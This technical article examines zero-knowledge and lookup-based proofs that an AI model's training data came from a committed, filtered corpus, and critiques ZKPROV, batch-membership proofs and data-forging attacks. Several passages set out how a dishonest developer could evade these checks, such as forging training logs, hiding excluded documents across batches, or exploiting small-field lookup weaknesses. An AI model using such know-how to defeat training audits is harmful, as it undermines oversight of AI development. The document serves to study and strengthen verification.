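Most lookup arguments treat the table as public, which is acceptable if it contains salted hashes. The developer may still want to hide which entries each batch uses, and cq was not designed for that. *Lookup Arguments*, by Campanelli, Faonio and colleagues, presents a variant called cq+ that hides them. Its proofs are also shorter, at 416 bytes instead of 480, because it runs one part of the protocol once where cq runs it twice. Proofs for all 894,000 batches would total about 372 megabytes, compared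 with 1.8 terabytes for separate Merkle paths. Another variant, zkcq+, hides the table as well and adds only one pairing, a computationally heavy operation, to each verification.

When the table is hidden, outsiders can't compute the commitment themselves, as they could with a public table, and have to accept the one the developer made. Campanelli and colleagues ran into this problem when they used lookups to prove the predictions of a secret decision tree, stored as a table with one row per node. A dishonest owner could include the same leaf twice with opposite labels, then prove either answer using valid lookups. The researchers had to add a separate proof that the table described a real tree. A hidden corpus needs a comparable proof, or an inspection, to show that the table holds only data that passed the filter.

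### Doing without a trusted setup

Log-derivative lookups also work with commitments made only from hashes, which need no trusted setup. According to Hafezi and colleagues, Stwo and SP1, two systems for proving general computer programs, use them this way. In *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, Papini and Haböck (2023) reduced the work such lookups take by proving the sums with GKR, an older protocol. The developer then has to commit to only one column besides the values themselves, the counts.

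Hash-based commitments cannot be added together the way KZG commitments can, so cached quotients do not work with them. The prover has to process the whole table again for each proof. That makes a separate proof for each of 894,000 batches impractical, but the developer could commit to every batch during training and prove them all together at the end. A single proof would cover 1.83 billion lookups in a table of 1.83 billion entries, and the prover would process the table only once. However, outsiders would learn nothing until the run is over. cq's main advantage for a training run is therefore that it allows checks during the run, or checks of only a few batches.

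### Sequences as rows

If the table contains hashes, an update proof still has to hash the tokens of every sequence, which takes 293 rounds per sequence. The developer can avoid this by putting the tokens themselves in the table.

The lookup has to keep each sequence whole and in order. If it checked each token separately, any text would pass, including an excluded paper, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains practically every token in the vocabulary.

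One method treats each sequence as a row and compresses the row to a single value with a random number α:

x_1 + α·x_2 + α²·x_3 + …

Different rows can collide for some values of α. For example, the rows (4, 7) and (14, 6) both give 74 when α = 10, but they give 67 and 68 when α = 9. Two different rows of 8,192 tokens collide for at most 8,191 values of α, so choosing α at random from a 254-bit range is safe if the developer committed to the rows before α was chosen. The compressed values then go through an ordinary lookup.

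This suits cq well, because the developer can preprocess each column separately and combine the stored results once α is known. With 14 tokens packed into each number, a sequence fills 586 columns. At 6.25 chip-hours per column, preprocessing takes about 3,700 chip-hours, or less than four hours on a thousand chips. The cached quotients take up about 60 terabytes, and each batch uses about 1.2 million of them. The verifier must also combine 586 column commitments for every batch. Hafezi and colleagues consider this inefficient for long rows, but it seems manageable for a regulator checking a run of this size.

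Campanelli and colleagues avoid the dependence on row length by labelling every cell with its row and column. A table with the rows (5, 8) and (2, 9) has the labelled cells (1, 1, 5), (1, 2, 8), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 9). If a developer tries to pass off (5, 9) as a row, the matching cells are (1, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 9). Both are in the table, but an additional check rejects them because their row labels differ. This method is less practical for long sequences. Even with 14 tokens per number, the labelled table would have more than a trillion entries. The trusted setup would have to be just as long, which is far beyond the limit of BLS12-381.

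Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2024) use segment lookups in *SublonK*. These divide the table into blocks of equal length and require each block in the batch to match a whole block of the table, with its entries in the same order. They developed the method for programs with many branches, such as a currency exchange that handles deposits, trades and withdrawals. Each branch is a block of constraints that is meaningless in any other order. The proof covers only the branches that ran. With eight branches, the method was about 4.6 times as fast as Plonk, the standard system they built on.

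A packed sequence has the same requirements as one of these branches. The work per batch would grow with the 16.8 million tokens in the batch, not with the 15 trillion in the corpus. Choudhuri and colleagues considered encoding a whole block as one very large number so that they could use plain cq, but rejected this as too inefficient. A sequence of 8,192 tokens would need a number of about 147,000 bits. Campanelli and colleagues describe segment lookups as essentially the same as their own simpler method for matrices, which they report is more efficient.

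A plain lookup also doesn't show where in the table a value came from. If a public seed determines the positions in each batch, the developer can add a column with the position of each sequence. The lookup then shows that the batch contains, for example, the sequence at position 812 rather than just any sequence from the corpus.

However the developer arranges the table, the lookup is useful only with another proof about the same values, as Hafezi and colleagues stress. In training, the update proof must therefore take its tokens from the same commitment that the lookup covers. Otherwise the two proofs can cover different data, as in the Delft prototype. Sharing a commitment is easiest if both proofs use the same kind of commitment and the same number system. This is a practical problem for cq, which needs numbers of about 254 bits, while many fast provers use 31-bit numbers.

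### Cancelling errors in a small field

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of language models with up to 32 billion parameters. For speed, it calculates modulo the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or about 2.13 billion, so that every number fits into one machine word. Log-derivative lookups have a weakness in such a small field, because p copies of a value outside the table can go undetected. Each copy of an outside value a adds 1/(γ − a) to the batch side of the equation, so p copies add p/(γ − a), which is zero modulo p.

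Solberg therefore requires the number of lookups in one argument to stay below p. The *LogUp* page in the documentation for Miden, another proof system, gives the same rule. Hafezi and colleagues write that the technique does not depend on a large field, but this is true only if the number of lookups stays below p.

One pass over the example corpus requires 1.83 billion lookups, about 86% of the limit. Two passes require 3.66 billion, which exceeds it. If the developer looked up labelled tokens one by one, even a single pass would require about 7,000 times as many lookups as the limit allows.

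The solution is to split the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, each with its own committed counts. One pass then needs two chunks and two passes need four. Choosing γ from a larger set of numbers does not help, because p copies of anything still add up to zero in an extension of the field. Solberg already draws γ from an extension with about 2^124 elements, because 2.13 billion possible values would be far too few for a safe random check.

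It would be hard to exploit this weakness to hide excluded documents, because each value outside the table has to appear a multiple of p times. In a two-pass run, the developer would have to fill 58% of all training sequences with identical copies of one forbidden sequence, which would ruin the model. The danger is greater if the same lookup argument also checks the arithmetic of the update proof. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens requires 700 billion lookups in *Sable*, and a cheat might well want to repeat the same invalid number billions of times. Splitting adds little work, so it is worth doing in both cases.

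### Every sequence exactly once

A developer who makes exactly one pass over the corpus can prove something stronger than membership. If every sequence appears once, all the counts are 1 and the equation becomes

∏ (X − f_i) = ∏ (X − t_j)

Here the f_i are the sequences from all the batches of the run. Cryptographers call this a permutation argument because it shows that one list is a reordering of the other.

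Suppose the table is 3, 5, 7, 11, the first batch is 7, 3 and the second is 11, 5. At γ = 13, the batch side is 6 · 10 · 2 · 8 = 960, and the table side is the same product in a different order. If the second batch is 11, 11 instead, the batch side falls to 6 · 10 · 2 · 2 = 240 and the check fails. A lookup argument would accept this run, with counts of 1, 0, 1 and 2 for the four table entries.

Omissions and repeats matter because a developer who hides the sampling could use them to concentrate training on a few retained sequences, such as news articles about dangerous research that the filter let through. A permutation argument rules this out without quotas or metadata labels, but it still lets the developer choose the order of the sequences.

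It is also simpler, because the developer needs no counts or cached quotients and does roughly one subtraction and one multiplication per entry on each side. The small-field limit disappears too, because it came from taking the derivative, and the derivative of (X − a)^p is zero modulo p. The product keeps every factor, however often it occurs, so the developer can also prove exactly two passes by squaring the factors on the table side. The check still needs a large enough range for γ.

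Real runs rarely use every sequence exactly once. If the last sequences do not fill a batch, or the developer skips some data after a crash, the two products no longer match. The developer can fix this by committing to a list of unused sequences and adding it to the batch side, ideally with a public limit on its length. Training the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took slightly more than one pass over the data, so their developers could have used a permutation argument for the full pass and a lookup argument for the remainder.

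## A dataset proof without the training computation: ZKPROV

Proving every weight update of a large model takes far more computation than proving where its data came from. ZKPROV, a system from 2025, tries to avoid that computation by linking a certified dataset to the model's weights and to each answer it gives, without proving any training step. But its equations hold for any weights the provider chooses, so users still have to trust the provider that the dataset shaped the model, as they do with batch-membership proofs.

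### From a hospital's records to a model's answer

ZKPROV involves three parties. An authority, such as a hospital, owns and certifies the datasets. A provider fine-tunes a language model on them. A user, such as a doctor, asks the model questions and receives each answer with a proof that it came from a model trained on certified data. The security analysis assumes that the authority is honest and that users follow the protocol but may try to learn what the records contain. The provider may cheat in any way, including by training on unauthorised data while claiming to have used a certified dataset.

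The hospital first computes the root of a Reckle tree, a kind of Merkle tree designed to need little computation to update. It then signs the root together with an identifier and attributes such as "cancer" or "age 65+". Several authorities, such as an ethics board and a data committee, could merge their signatures into one short signature.

The provider checks the signature and fine-tunes the base model. For each layer, it subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the weight change ΔW. It also generates a pseudorandom list of numbers v, called a challenge vector, with one number per weight. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

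B = ΔW · v

The provider then commits to the signature, the signed description, the base weights, the weight changes and the B values. When the doctor asks a question, the provider picks the dataset whose attributes match it best, generates an answer, and proves four things in zero knowledge:

1. The authority's signature is valid for the committed description.
2. Each B is the correct product of the committed weight change and the challenge vector.
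3. Each weight change equals the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights.
4. A hash ties the committed description to this question and this answer, so nobody can attach an old proof to a new answer.

A model can have dozens of layers, and the second and third claims must hold for each one. ZKPROV handles them with HyperNova, a recursive proof system based on folding. Folding uses a random multiplier to merge two claims of the same form into one. If either claim is false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too. The provider folds in the layers one at a time and proves only the final merged claim.

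### Any weights pass

The main property ZKPROV claims is dataset exposure binding, which means that if a proof is valid, the authorised dataset must have influenced the model's weights.

For example, suppose a layer has three base weights, (4, 1, 6), and honest fine-tuning changes them to (5, 1, 4). The weight change is then (1, 0, −2). With the challenge vector (3, 7, 2), B is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1.

Suppose the provider trains on forbidden data instead and gets the weights (9, 3, 6). The weight change is (5, 2, 0), and B is 15 + 14 + 0 = 29. The provider commits to this weight change and to 29, and the second claim is true. The value 29 would expose the cheat only if someone had fixed B at −1 in advance from an honest run, but in ZKPROV the provider computes B itself. The provider could even skip fine-tuning, which would make every weight change and every B zero.

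The other claims don't help. The signature shows that the authority certified a dataset, but not how the provider used it. The third claim can't fail, because the published commitments cover only the base weights and the weight change, and the fine-tuned weights are their sum. The hash in the fourth claim can be computed with any text as the answer, including another model's output.

The dataset also has no effect on the challenge vectors. ZKPROV describes the vectors as derived from the certified metadata, but its formula uses only fixed labels, the layer number and random numbers that the provider picks to hide two of the commitments. None of the proofs opens the tree of records either. A provider with the signed description could therefore delete the patient records and still produce valid proofs.

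The formal security theorem covers much less than the promised guarantee. Under the theorem, an attack succeeds only if the proof contains a signature on a description that the authority never signed. The security argument covers four kinds of forgery, one for each claim, but does not cover training on other data. ZKPROV gives no separate definition or proof for dataset exposure binding.

ZKPROV shows that the provider holds a validly signed description of the dataset and has tied it to one particular answer, which could stop a provider from inventing a certificate. ZKPROV acknowledges that its system does not verify computation, and suggests combining it with a proof of training, such as Kaizen, and a proof that the model produced the answer. The proof of training would then have to establish the link between dataset and weights that ZKPROV was meant to provide.

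### What the low cost buys

The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. Three passes in batches of eight come to 300 weight updates. ZKPROV proves none of these updates, which is the main reason it can be fast enough to run on a laptop.

The reported times are also unreliable. In one experiment the researchers varied the number of layers, and in another they kept eight layers and varied the number of datasets. Both gave exactly the same times:

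| Proving time | Checking time | Layers experiment | Datasets experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 843.06 ms | 427.64 ms | 8 layers | 1 dataset |
| 1,128.70 ms | 727.44 ms | 16 layers | 2 datasets |
| 1,450.20 ms | 1,055.40 ms | 32 layers | 3 datasets |

The first row could describe the same measurement, but it would be surprising for the other two to match to a hundredth of a millisecond. The paper's comparison with other systems gives a proving time of 122 seconds, about 84 times the largest figure here.

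The size of the proof is puzzling too. Checking B directly takes one multiplication per weight, or 800,000 for the model in the datasets experiment, but the paper reports only about 10,000 constraints for one dataset. It mentions customised gates but doesn't explain how they could account for the difference.

### A membership proof needs no model

Batch-membership proofs use sounder mathematics, but they prove a statement that doesn't mention the weights either. Let C be the published commitment to the corpus, and let c_1, …, c_T be the commitments to the batches. The developer proves that it knows a corpus d_1, …, d_N matching C and batches b_1, …, b_T matching c_1, …, c_T such that

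for every step t and every row k, b_t,k = d_j for some j.

In the 15-trillion-token run, T is about 894,000, k runs from 1 to 2,048, and N is about 1.83 billion. The statement does not include the model's weights, usually written θ.

Anyone with the corpus could therefore produce a valid proof without training a model. They would pick 2,048 sequences at random, commit to them as batch 1, repeat this 894,000 times, and run the lookup argument. If the table contains only published salted hashes, they wouldn't need the text. The proof system is still sound, because soundness only prevents proofs of false statements and every batch does come from the corpus.

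Leaving out the training computation would save a great deal of work. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that is more than four million chip-hours. Preprocessing the corpus for cq takes perhaps a day on a few chips, and the batch proofs need no training hardware.

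A developer could produce the same proof just as easily for a model trained on the excluded documents, or for a file of random numbers, as for a model trained on the committed batches. An outsider who suspects the developer of lying therefore learns almost nothing from it.

Conversely, a proof about the weights can leave out the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, proves that a committed model with a declared architecture and objective reaches a stated score on a public dataset, but not which data it was trained on. A developer could publish this proof beside a batch-membership proof, and both could be correct even if the model was never trained on those batches. By contrast, the proof of training in *ZKBoost* establishes in a single statement that the training algorithm derived the model from the dataset.

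### Three missing facts about the weights

We can write an honest run as a chain. Each step takes the current weights θ and the current optimiser state s, which holds running averages of earlier gradients, and combines them with a batch:

(θ_t, s_t) = Update(θ_t−1, s_t−1, b_t)

The run starts from a declared θ_0 and s_0, and the developer releases θ_T. A batch-membership proof covers only the batches b_t, so an outsider needs three more facts to conclude that the released model learned only from the committed corpus.

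**The updates used the proved batches.** A developer could send the chips different batches, or send the right tokens but change how much each one counts. Training software usually multiplies each token's error by a weight, which is zero for padding. A developer could set the weight to zero for most of a batch and train on only a few chosen passages, while every row still passed the membership check.

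**No other updates took place.** Extra training could come before the first recorded step if θ_0 is a checkpoint from an earlier run on the excluded papers. It could also come between recorded steps or after the last one. A developer can also change the weights without training, by averaging them with those of another model. The optimiser state can carry gradients from excluded text into the first recorded steps. *Training Witnesses* aims to rule out undeclared updates, so it records the optimiser state as well as the weights before and after each step.

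The simplest way to check that the released weights are the result of training is to compare a hash of the public file with a commitment to the final weights, θ_T. But developers often convert weights to a less precise number format before release, which changes the file's hash. They would then have to prove the conversion too, or publish the final weights in the original format so that anyone could repeat the conversion.

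Tests on the finished model can't easily establish the second fact. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish precision, which is whether the disclosed data were used, from recall, which is whether the developer disclosed all the data it used. A promise that excluded documents never reached training concerns recall, which they consider very difficult to verify when nobody knows which undisclosed data to test for.

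*vTune* lets a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model on the customer's data check whether the company returned the original model unchanged. The customer adds a few backdoor examples to the data, which pair unusual prompts with set responses, then tests statistically whether the returned model has learned them. This would catch a provider that skipped fine-tuning, which ZKPROV cannot do, but a model that had also trained on a thousand forbidden papers could still pass.

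Developers can try to establish the missing facts by proving the updates, replaying a sample of them, or running the loader on hardware that attests to the code it runs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which takes the first approach. The provider commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request further proofs about either, such as a proof that the dataset contains nothing on a blocklist.

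### Training after the pretraining corpus

Even a complete proof of pretraining covers only part of a modern language model's training. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces the attempts that score well. The pretraining commitment does not include the data for these later stages.

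Fine-tuning needs little new cryptography. The developer can filter the examples, commit to them, and prove membership as before. But each stage needs its own root, and someone has to check that it starts from the previous stage's final weights. If another model wrote the examples, a filter can check the text, but that model may have been trained on documents that the developer excluded from its own corpus.

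Reinforcement learning is harder because much of the data doesn't exist until the model writes it. The developer can commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring code and the random seeds, but not to the model's attempts. An attempt may also include outside material, such as when a model with a search tool looks up a virology question and retrieves one of the excluded papers. Developers commonly stop the model from learning to predict retrieved text, but they still train it on what it wrote after reading the paper. A membership check would have to cover the search results, or the developer would have to run the same filter on them before the model sees them.

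How much these gaps matter depends on the model. A few stray papers late in training might have little effect on the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, which resisted long fine-tuning on such papers. But the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues easily regained their lost abilities. For such a model, a proof that covers only pretraining offers almost no assurance about the released file.

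In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose verifying pretraining first and using the result as a root of trust for later versions. This order is sensible because all later versions inherit the pretrained weights. But until the later stages have their own proofs, a developer can make a verified claim only about the pretrained model, which may not be the one it releases.

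### Catching the wrong file

A batch-membership proof is more useful against mistakes. A large developer may keep the raw corpus, several filtered versions and copies at different sites. A wrong path in a configuration file could send unfiltered text to the training run, and the resulting model might look normal on general benchmarks.

A loader that hashes every row and looks it up in the committed list would catch the use of the unfiltered file almost immediately. Suppose the example corpus has the same average document length and filter rate as *Deep Ignorance*. Each row then contains pieces of about seven documents, and the filter removed about one document in twelve. Even if packing left all the other rows unchanged, around 46% of the rows in the unfiltered file would contain a piece of a removed document, so a batch of 2,048 rows would have practically no chance of passing.

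An outdated snapshot is harder to notice because it may differ very little from the current one. If the developer improves the filter and removes another 1,000 of about 12.5 billion documents, but one site keeps the old copy, spot checks could easily miss the difference. A loader that checks every row would stop at the first row that differs, before the chips train on it.

The check has to come after the loader has assembled the batch, because an earlier check of the file names or the stored files would miss errors in the loader. Large runs split the loading among many machines, and each machine has to check its own share. The added work is small, since a batch is about 67 megabytes at four bytes per token, and one processor core can hash that in well under a second.

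Even a harmless change to the tokeniser or packing settings can make most rows fail, so there will be false alarms. The developer would have to find the cause before continuing, but an unexplained difference between the planned and actual data is worth investigating anyway.

None of this requires a zero-knowledge proof, since the developer can compare hashes internally. A public proof helps outsiders who trust the developer to be honest but not to be careful. A company choosing a model to build on may well be in this position. A government checking a rival state's compliance with a treaty can't assume the developer is honest, so it should give the proof very little weight on its own.

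| What goes wrong | Mistake or deceit? | Does the membership check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The loader reads the unfiltered file | Mistake | Yes, almost certainly in the first batch |
| One site uses an outdated snapshot | Mistake | Yes, at the first changed row |
| The run starts from the wrong checkpoint | Mistake | No |
| The filter misses a hazardous paper | Mistake | No |
| The developer records clean batches but trains on others | Deceit | No |
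| The developer adds a few unrecorded batches | Deceit | No |

### A claim that later evidence can disprove

The limited proof can still make deceit riskier. A developer who says "We filtered hazardous biology from our training data" can explain away almost any discovery by replying that the filter missed a paper. A developer who publishes a commitment and declares that every batch came from the committed corpus makes a much more exact claim. According to Shen and colleagues, California's AB 2013 asks developers only for high-level summaries of their datasets.

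Suppose someone gets the model to output three pages of an excluded paper a year after release. The developer can't add the paper to the committed corpus afterwards, and an inspector with access to the corpus can search it for the passage. If the passage isn't there, the declaration is probably false. The developer has a good explanation if, for example, a retained news article quotes all three pages. Failing to extract the paper would not clear the developer, since models can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

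Evidence could also come from people. Shen and colleagues expect that some checks of data disclosures may have to begin with complaints from data workers or vendors who know the published information is wrong. An engineer might keep a log from the real data loader. If the log includes a sequence whose hash is not in the committed list, the developer has to explain that specific sequence.

This only works if the developer keeps the corpus and the nonces, and if someone has the power to demand them. An inspector can do little with a commitment to a corpus that the developer has deleted. A regulator could require developers to keep the corpus and nonces for as long as the model is in use, and treat failure to produce them as a failed check.

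A stronger proof would also need the batch commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a similar approach, in which provenance records establish which datasets were eligible and proofs establish which batches and updates the developer used. To make such a proof possible later, the developer should publish each c_t during the run and save enough checkpoints to replay individual steps. An inspector who later asks about step 500,000 can then insist on the batch that the developer committed to at the time. Without that commitment, the developer could look for a different batch that produces the same update.

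## When different data explain the same update: the forgeability results

Two different batches can change a model's weights in almost the same way. A developer who trained on an excluded document may therefore be able to write a training record that leaves the document out and still fits the saved weights. Researchers call this data forging, and they disagree about how big a threat it is. Much of the disagreement is about how closely a replayed update has to match the recorded one.

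The problem first came up in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove a person's data from a trained model, for example after a request under European privacy law. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* how a company could prove to an auditor that it had retrained its model without that data.

### A valid log with the wrong data

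The obvious evidence is a log of the weights and the batch at every step. The auditor loads the weights from before a step, replays the step with the logged batch, and compares the result with the next weights in the log. Leaving out the optimiser state, the log is valid if every step satisfies

distance(θ_t, Update(θ_t−1, b_t)) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is there because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest replay may not match exactly.

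A forging map turns a valid log for one dataset into a valid log for another by replacing only the batches and keeping all the weights. If such a map exists from dataset D to dataset D′, D′ forges D. When D′ is D without one document, the company can hand over a valid log that omits the document, even though the model was trained on it.

Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w·x. With squared error, the gradient for one example is (w·x − y)·x. Suppose w is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains an excluded example:

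| Batch | Examples (x, y) | Gradients | Average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (2, 5) excluded, (1, 3) | −6, −2 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Exact forgery | (4, 5), (1, 5) | −4, −4 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Near forgery | (3, 4.3), (1, 5) | −3.9, −4 | −3.95 | 1.395 |

Nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer used the first batch or the second. The third batch misses by 0.005, so it passes if the tolerance is 0.01 and fails if it is 0.001.

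The learning rate matters too. If it drops to 0.001, a batch with an average gradient of −4 moves the weight by 0.004 and one with −10 moves it by 0.010. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would accept either batch in place of the other. The tolerance therefore has to shrink with the updates, which are often smallest at the start and end of a run.

### Why averaging makes forging easier

The training step uses the average gradient of the batch, and averages of large samples tend to be close together. Let μ be the mean gradient over all possible examples and σ² the variance, added up over all the weights. For a batch of n examples, Chebyshev's inequality gives

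P(|batch average − μ| ≥ δ) ≤ σ²/(n·δ²)

Suppose μ is −4 and σ is 2 in the one-weight model. With 2,048 examples per batch, the chance that a batch's average is more than 0.2 away from −4 is at most 4/(2,048 · 0.04), or about 5%. So at least 95% of batches have averages within 0.2 of −4, and any two of those averages differ by at most 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights differ by at most 0.04.

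Thudi and colleagues extended this argument to whole logs. They proved that a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data from the same source can forge logs within any tolerance above zero, using data that share no examples with the original.

The theorem guarantees much less for a run of realistic size, because every step has to match. For the 894,000 steps of the 15-trillion-token run, with 2,048 sequences per batch, it guarantees a forgery with probability one half only if the tolerance is about 50σ, or fifty times the typical distance between one example's gradient and the mean. No sensible verifier would allow a tolerance that large. The guarantee is only a lower limit, so tighter forgeries may exist, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

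It also assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, but excluded documents differ from retained ones by design. Suppose their gradients in the one-weight model average −9 instead of −4. A batch of only excluded documents then averages about −9, far from the average of any ordinary retained batch. A single excluded sequence among 2,048 shifts the average by only 5/2,048, or about 0.002, far less than the normal variation between batches (about 0.04).

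A developer who wanted to hide the biology papers from *Deep Ignorance* would therefore do better to spread them out. The papers would fill about 18,300 sequences, so with one sequence per batch they would affect about 18,300 steps, or about 2% of the total, instead of nine steps. Each step would be easier to forge, but the developer would have to forge all of them.

### The 2021 experiments and their conclusion

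Thudi and colleagues ran their experiments on LeNet5, a small image model, using the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They picked steps whose batch contained a particular image and replaced the batch with one that did not. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶. When they drew replacements from just 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the difference sharply, as the theory predicts.

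"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither the final weights nor a log of weights and batches can prove that a data point was absent from training. The only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular algorithm that outsiders can check.

Verifiable computation, such as a proof of training, would show which data went into each calculation. Thudi and colleagues warned that this is not quite enough, because a developer could first train on the forbidden data, then find a forged log and run the proof on that. They suggested that restricting where the data come from might help. A corpus commitment is one such restriction, but the developer can still choose from a very large number of possible batches.

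### Why an exact match is much harder

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replied that a near match should not count. Training is deterministic if the seeds, software and hardware are fixed, so a verifier has no reason to accept a batch that gives even slightly different weights. Their test can prove that no other batch from a given set of examples produces exactly the same update.

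The test relies on odd and even numbers. Suppose two different batches of the same size have the same total gradient. When we subtract one total from the other, examples that appear in both batches cancel. The remaining gradients each appear once, with a plus or minus sign, and add up to zero for every weight. Zero is even, and changing a whole number's sign doesn't change whether it is odd, so at every weight, the number of remaining gradients with odd values must be even.

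For example, Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, gives three gradients that become whole numbers when multiplied by four:

- (4, 8, 15)
- (−8, 5, 8)
- (1, 8, 4)

The first gradient has an odd number only in the third position, the second gradient only in the second position, and the third gradient only in the first position. Whichever gradients we add or subtract, at least one position contains exactly one odd number, so the total can't be zero. No two different batches from these three examples can therefore give the same update.

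For a real model, the test stores the last binary digit of every number in every gradient and checks by Gaussian elimination whether any combination could cancel. If none could, the step is provably unforgeable; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

The thesis reports results for 25 checkpoints each of LeNet5 and a small ResNet, and five of a small VGG network with 5.7 million weights. All 55 were unforgeable. Tests took an average of 23 seconds for LeNet5 and about 2 hours 40 minutes for the VGG network. The experiments followed the set-up of earlier forging studies, which accepted near matches and so had judged such checkpoints forgeable.

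The proof covers only one step at a time, and only replacements from the examples tested. It also requires fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits after the point, whereas real training uses floating-point numbers. An unforgeable log also doesn't rule out a completely different series of weights that ends at the same model. A developer who publishes commitments to intermediate weights during training cannot later switch to such a series.

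### Forging errors and hardware noise

Requiring an exact match can also wrongly flag honest developers. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100 both times, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips order the additions partly for speed, and the order can differ from one run to the next.

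In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether forging errors could be mistaken for this hardware noise. They trained four small models on tables, images and text, replayed each step ten times, and recorded the largest difference. They then ran the published forging attacks on the image and text models and compared the resulting errors with that difference.

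With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the noise was never larger than about 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet it was around 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip. The error of 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5 is therefore about a hundred times larger than the noise, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways. The gap depended on how much of the batch the forger had to replace and on the number format:

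| What the forger replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One example | 32-bit or float16 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | Similar, or about 10 times larger |

The range for single examples is wide because their gradients differ in size. If the model already predicts an example well, its gradient is small, and another well-predicted example can replace it without changing the average much. An example that the model predicts badly has a large gradient that is hard to imitate, especially early in training. To erase an example from the log, the forger has to replace it every time it appears, so one badly matched step is enough to reveal the forgery.

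Suliman and colleagues concluded that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but the verifier has to know how much noise to expect. In one experiment, settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced the noise to zero when the same type of chip replayed the step, but left an error of about 10⁻⁶ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. A verifier that measured noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own RTX 4090 and used that as the limit could reject an honest developer who had trained on a V100. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ might let some forgeries pass.

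One solution is to make different chips produce identical results. Rounding to fewer digits removes most differences, but two nearly equal values can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 1.4999 rounds to 1 and 1.5001 rounds to 2. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have the developer train at higher precision and record which way it rounded certain intermediate values, so that the auditor can round them the same way.

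For high-stakes checks of a retained corpus, the strict position of Baluta and colleagues seems the better starting point. A developer who wants to benefit from a verified claim can reasonably be expected to train deterministically and give the verifier access to the same type of hardware. If that is impossible, the verifier should measure the noise for that combination of chips instead of accepting a general allowance.

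### Exact matches exist, but the data may not be valid

The published attacks looked for replacements in existing datasets. Suliman and colleagues also asked whether someone could construct new examples that give exactly the same gradient. They proved that this is impossible for fully connected networks with a batch size of one, if each example belongs to exactly one class. It can be possible with larger batches, because the effects of changing different examples can cancel.

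A linear model that adds two features shows how. Suppose its prediction is x₁ + x₂ and the batch contains (3, 1) with label 2 and (2, 5) with label 8. The predictions are 4 and 7, so the errors are 2 and −1. For squared error, the total gradient is

2·(3, 1) − 1·(2, 5) = (4, −3)

If the examples are instead (4, 0) and (4, 3), the predictions are still 4 and 7, so the errors stay the same. The total gradient is 2·(4, 0) − 1·(4, 3) = (4, −3), as before.

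The general proof works the same way. It looks for changes that leave the output of the network's first layer untouched and cancel out in that layer's gradient. Infinitely many such changes exist if

d·n > h·(d + n)

where d is the number of input values per example, n the number of examples and h the width of the first layer. The left side counts the values that the forger can change, and the right side counts the equations they must satisfy. For MNIST images with 784 pixels, a batch of 32 and a first layer of eight units, that is 25,088 values and 6,528 equations. If the layer has 100 units, the batch needs at least 115 images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exact forgeries can exist in other cases too.

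Most solutions, however, are not valid data. A pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255, but the equations usually give fractions or values outside that range. Even in the linear case, doubling the changes turns the first example into (5, −1), which is invalid if features can't be negative. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid solutions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding them may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

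Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) found in *The Measure of Deception* that near matches become rare as the tolerance tightens. Under certain conditions, the volume of data points that match a given gradient within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input values and r depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so with ten input values, a tolerance ten times smaller lowers the upper bound on this volume by a factor of 10,000. They suggest that forged data would look unusual enough for an auditor to detect with statistical tests. But their theorems measure volumes in a continuous space, and text consists of discrete tokens, so the results don't carry over directly to language models.

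### What forging means for a committed corpus

A corpus commitment makes forging harder because replacements must be committed sequences, so a developer can't invent one after seeing which gradient it has to match. If the developer also commits to each batch during the run, it has to find any replacement before publishing that batch's commitment.

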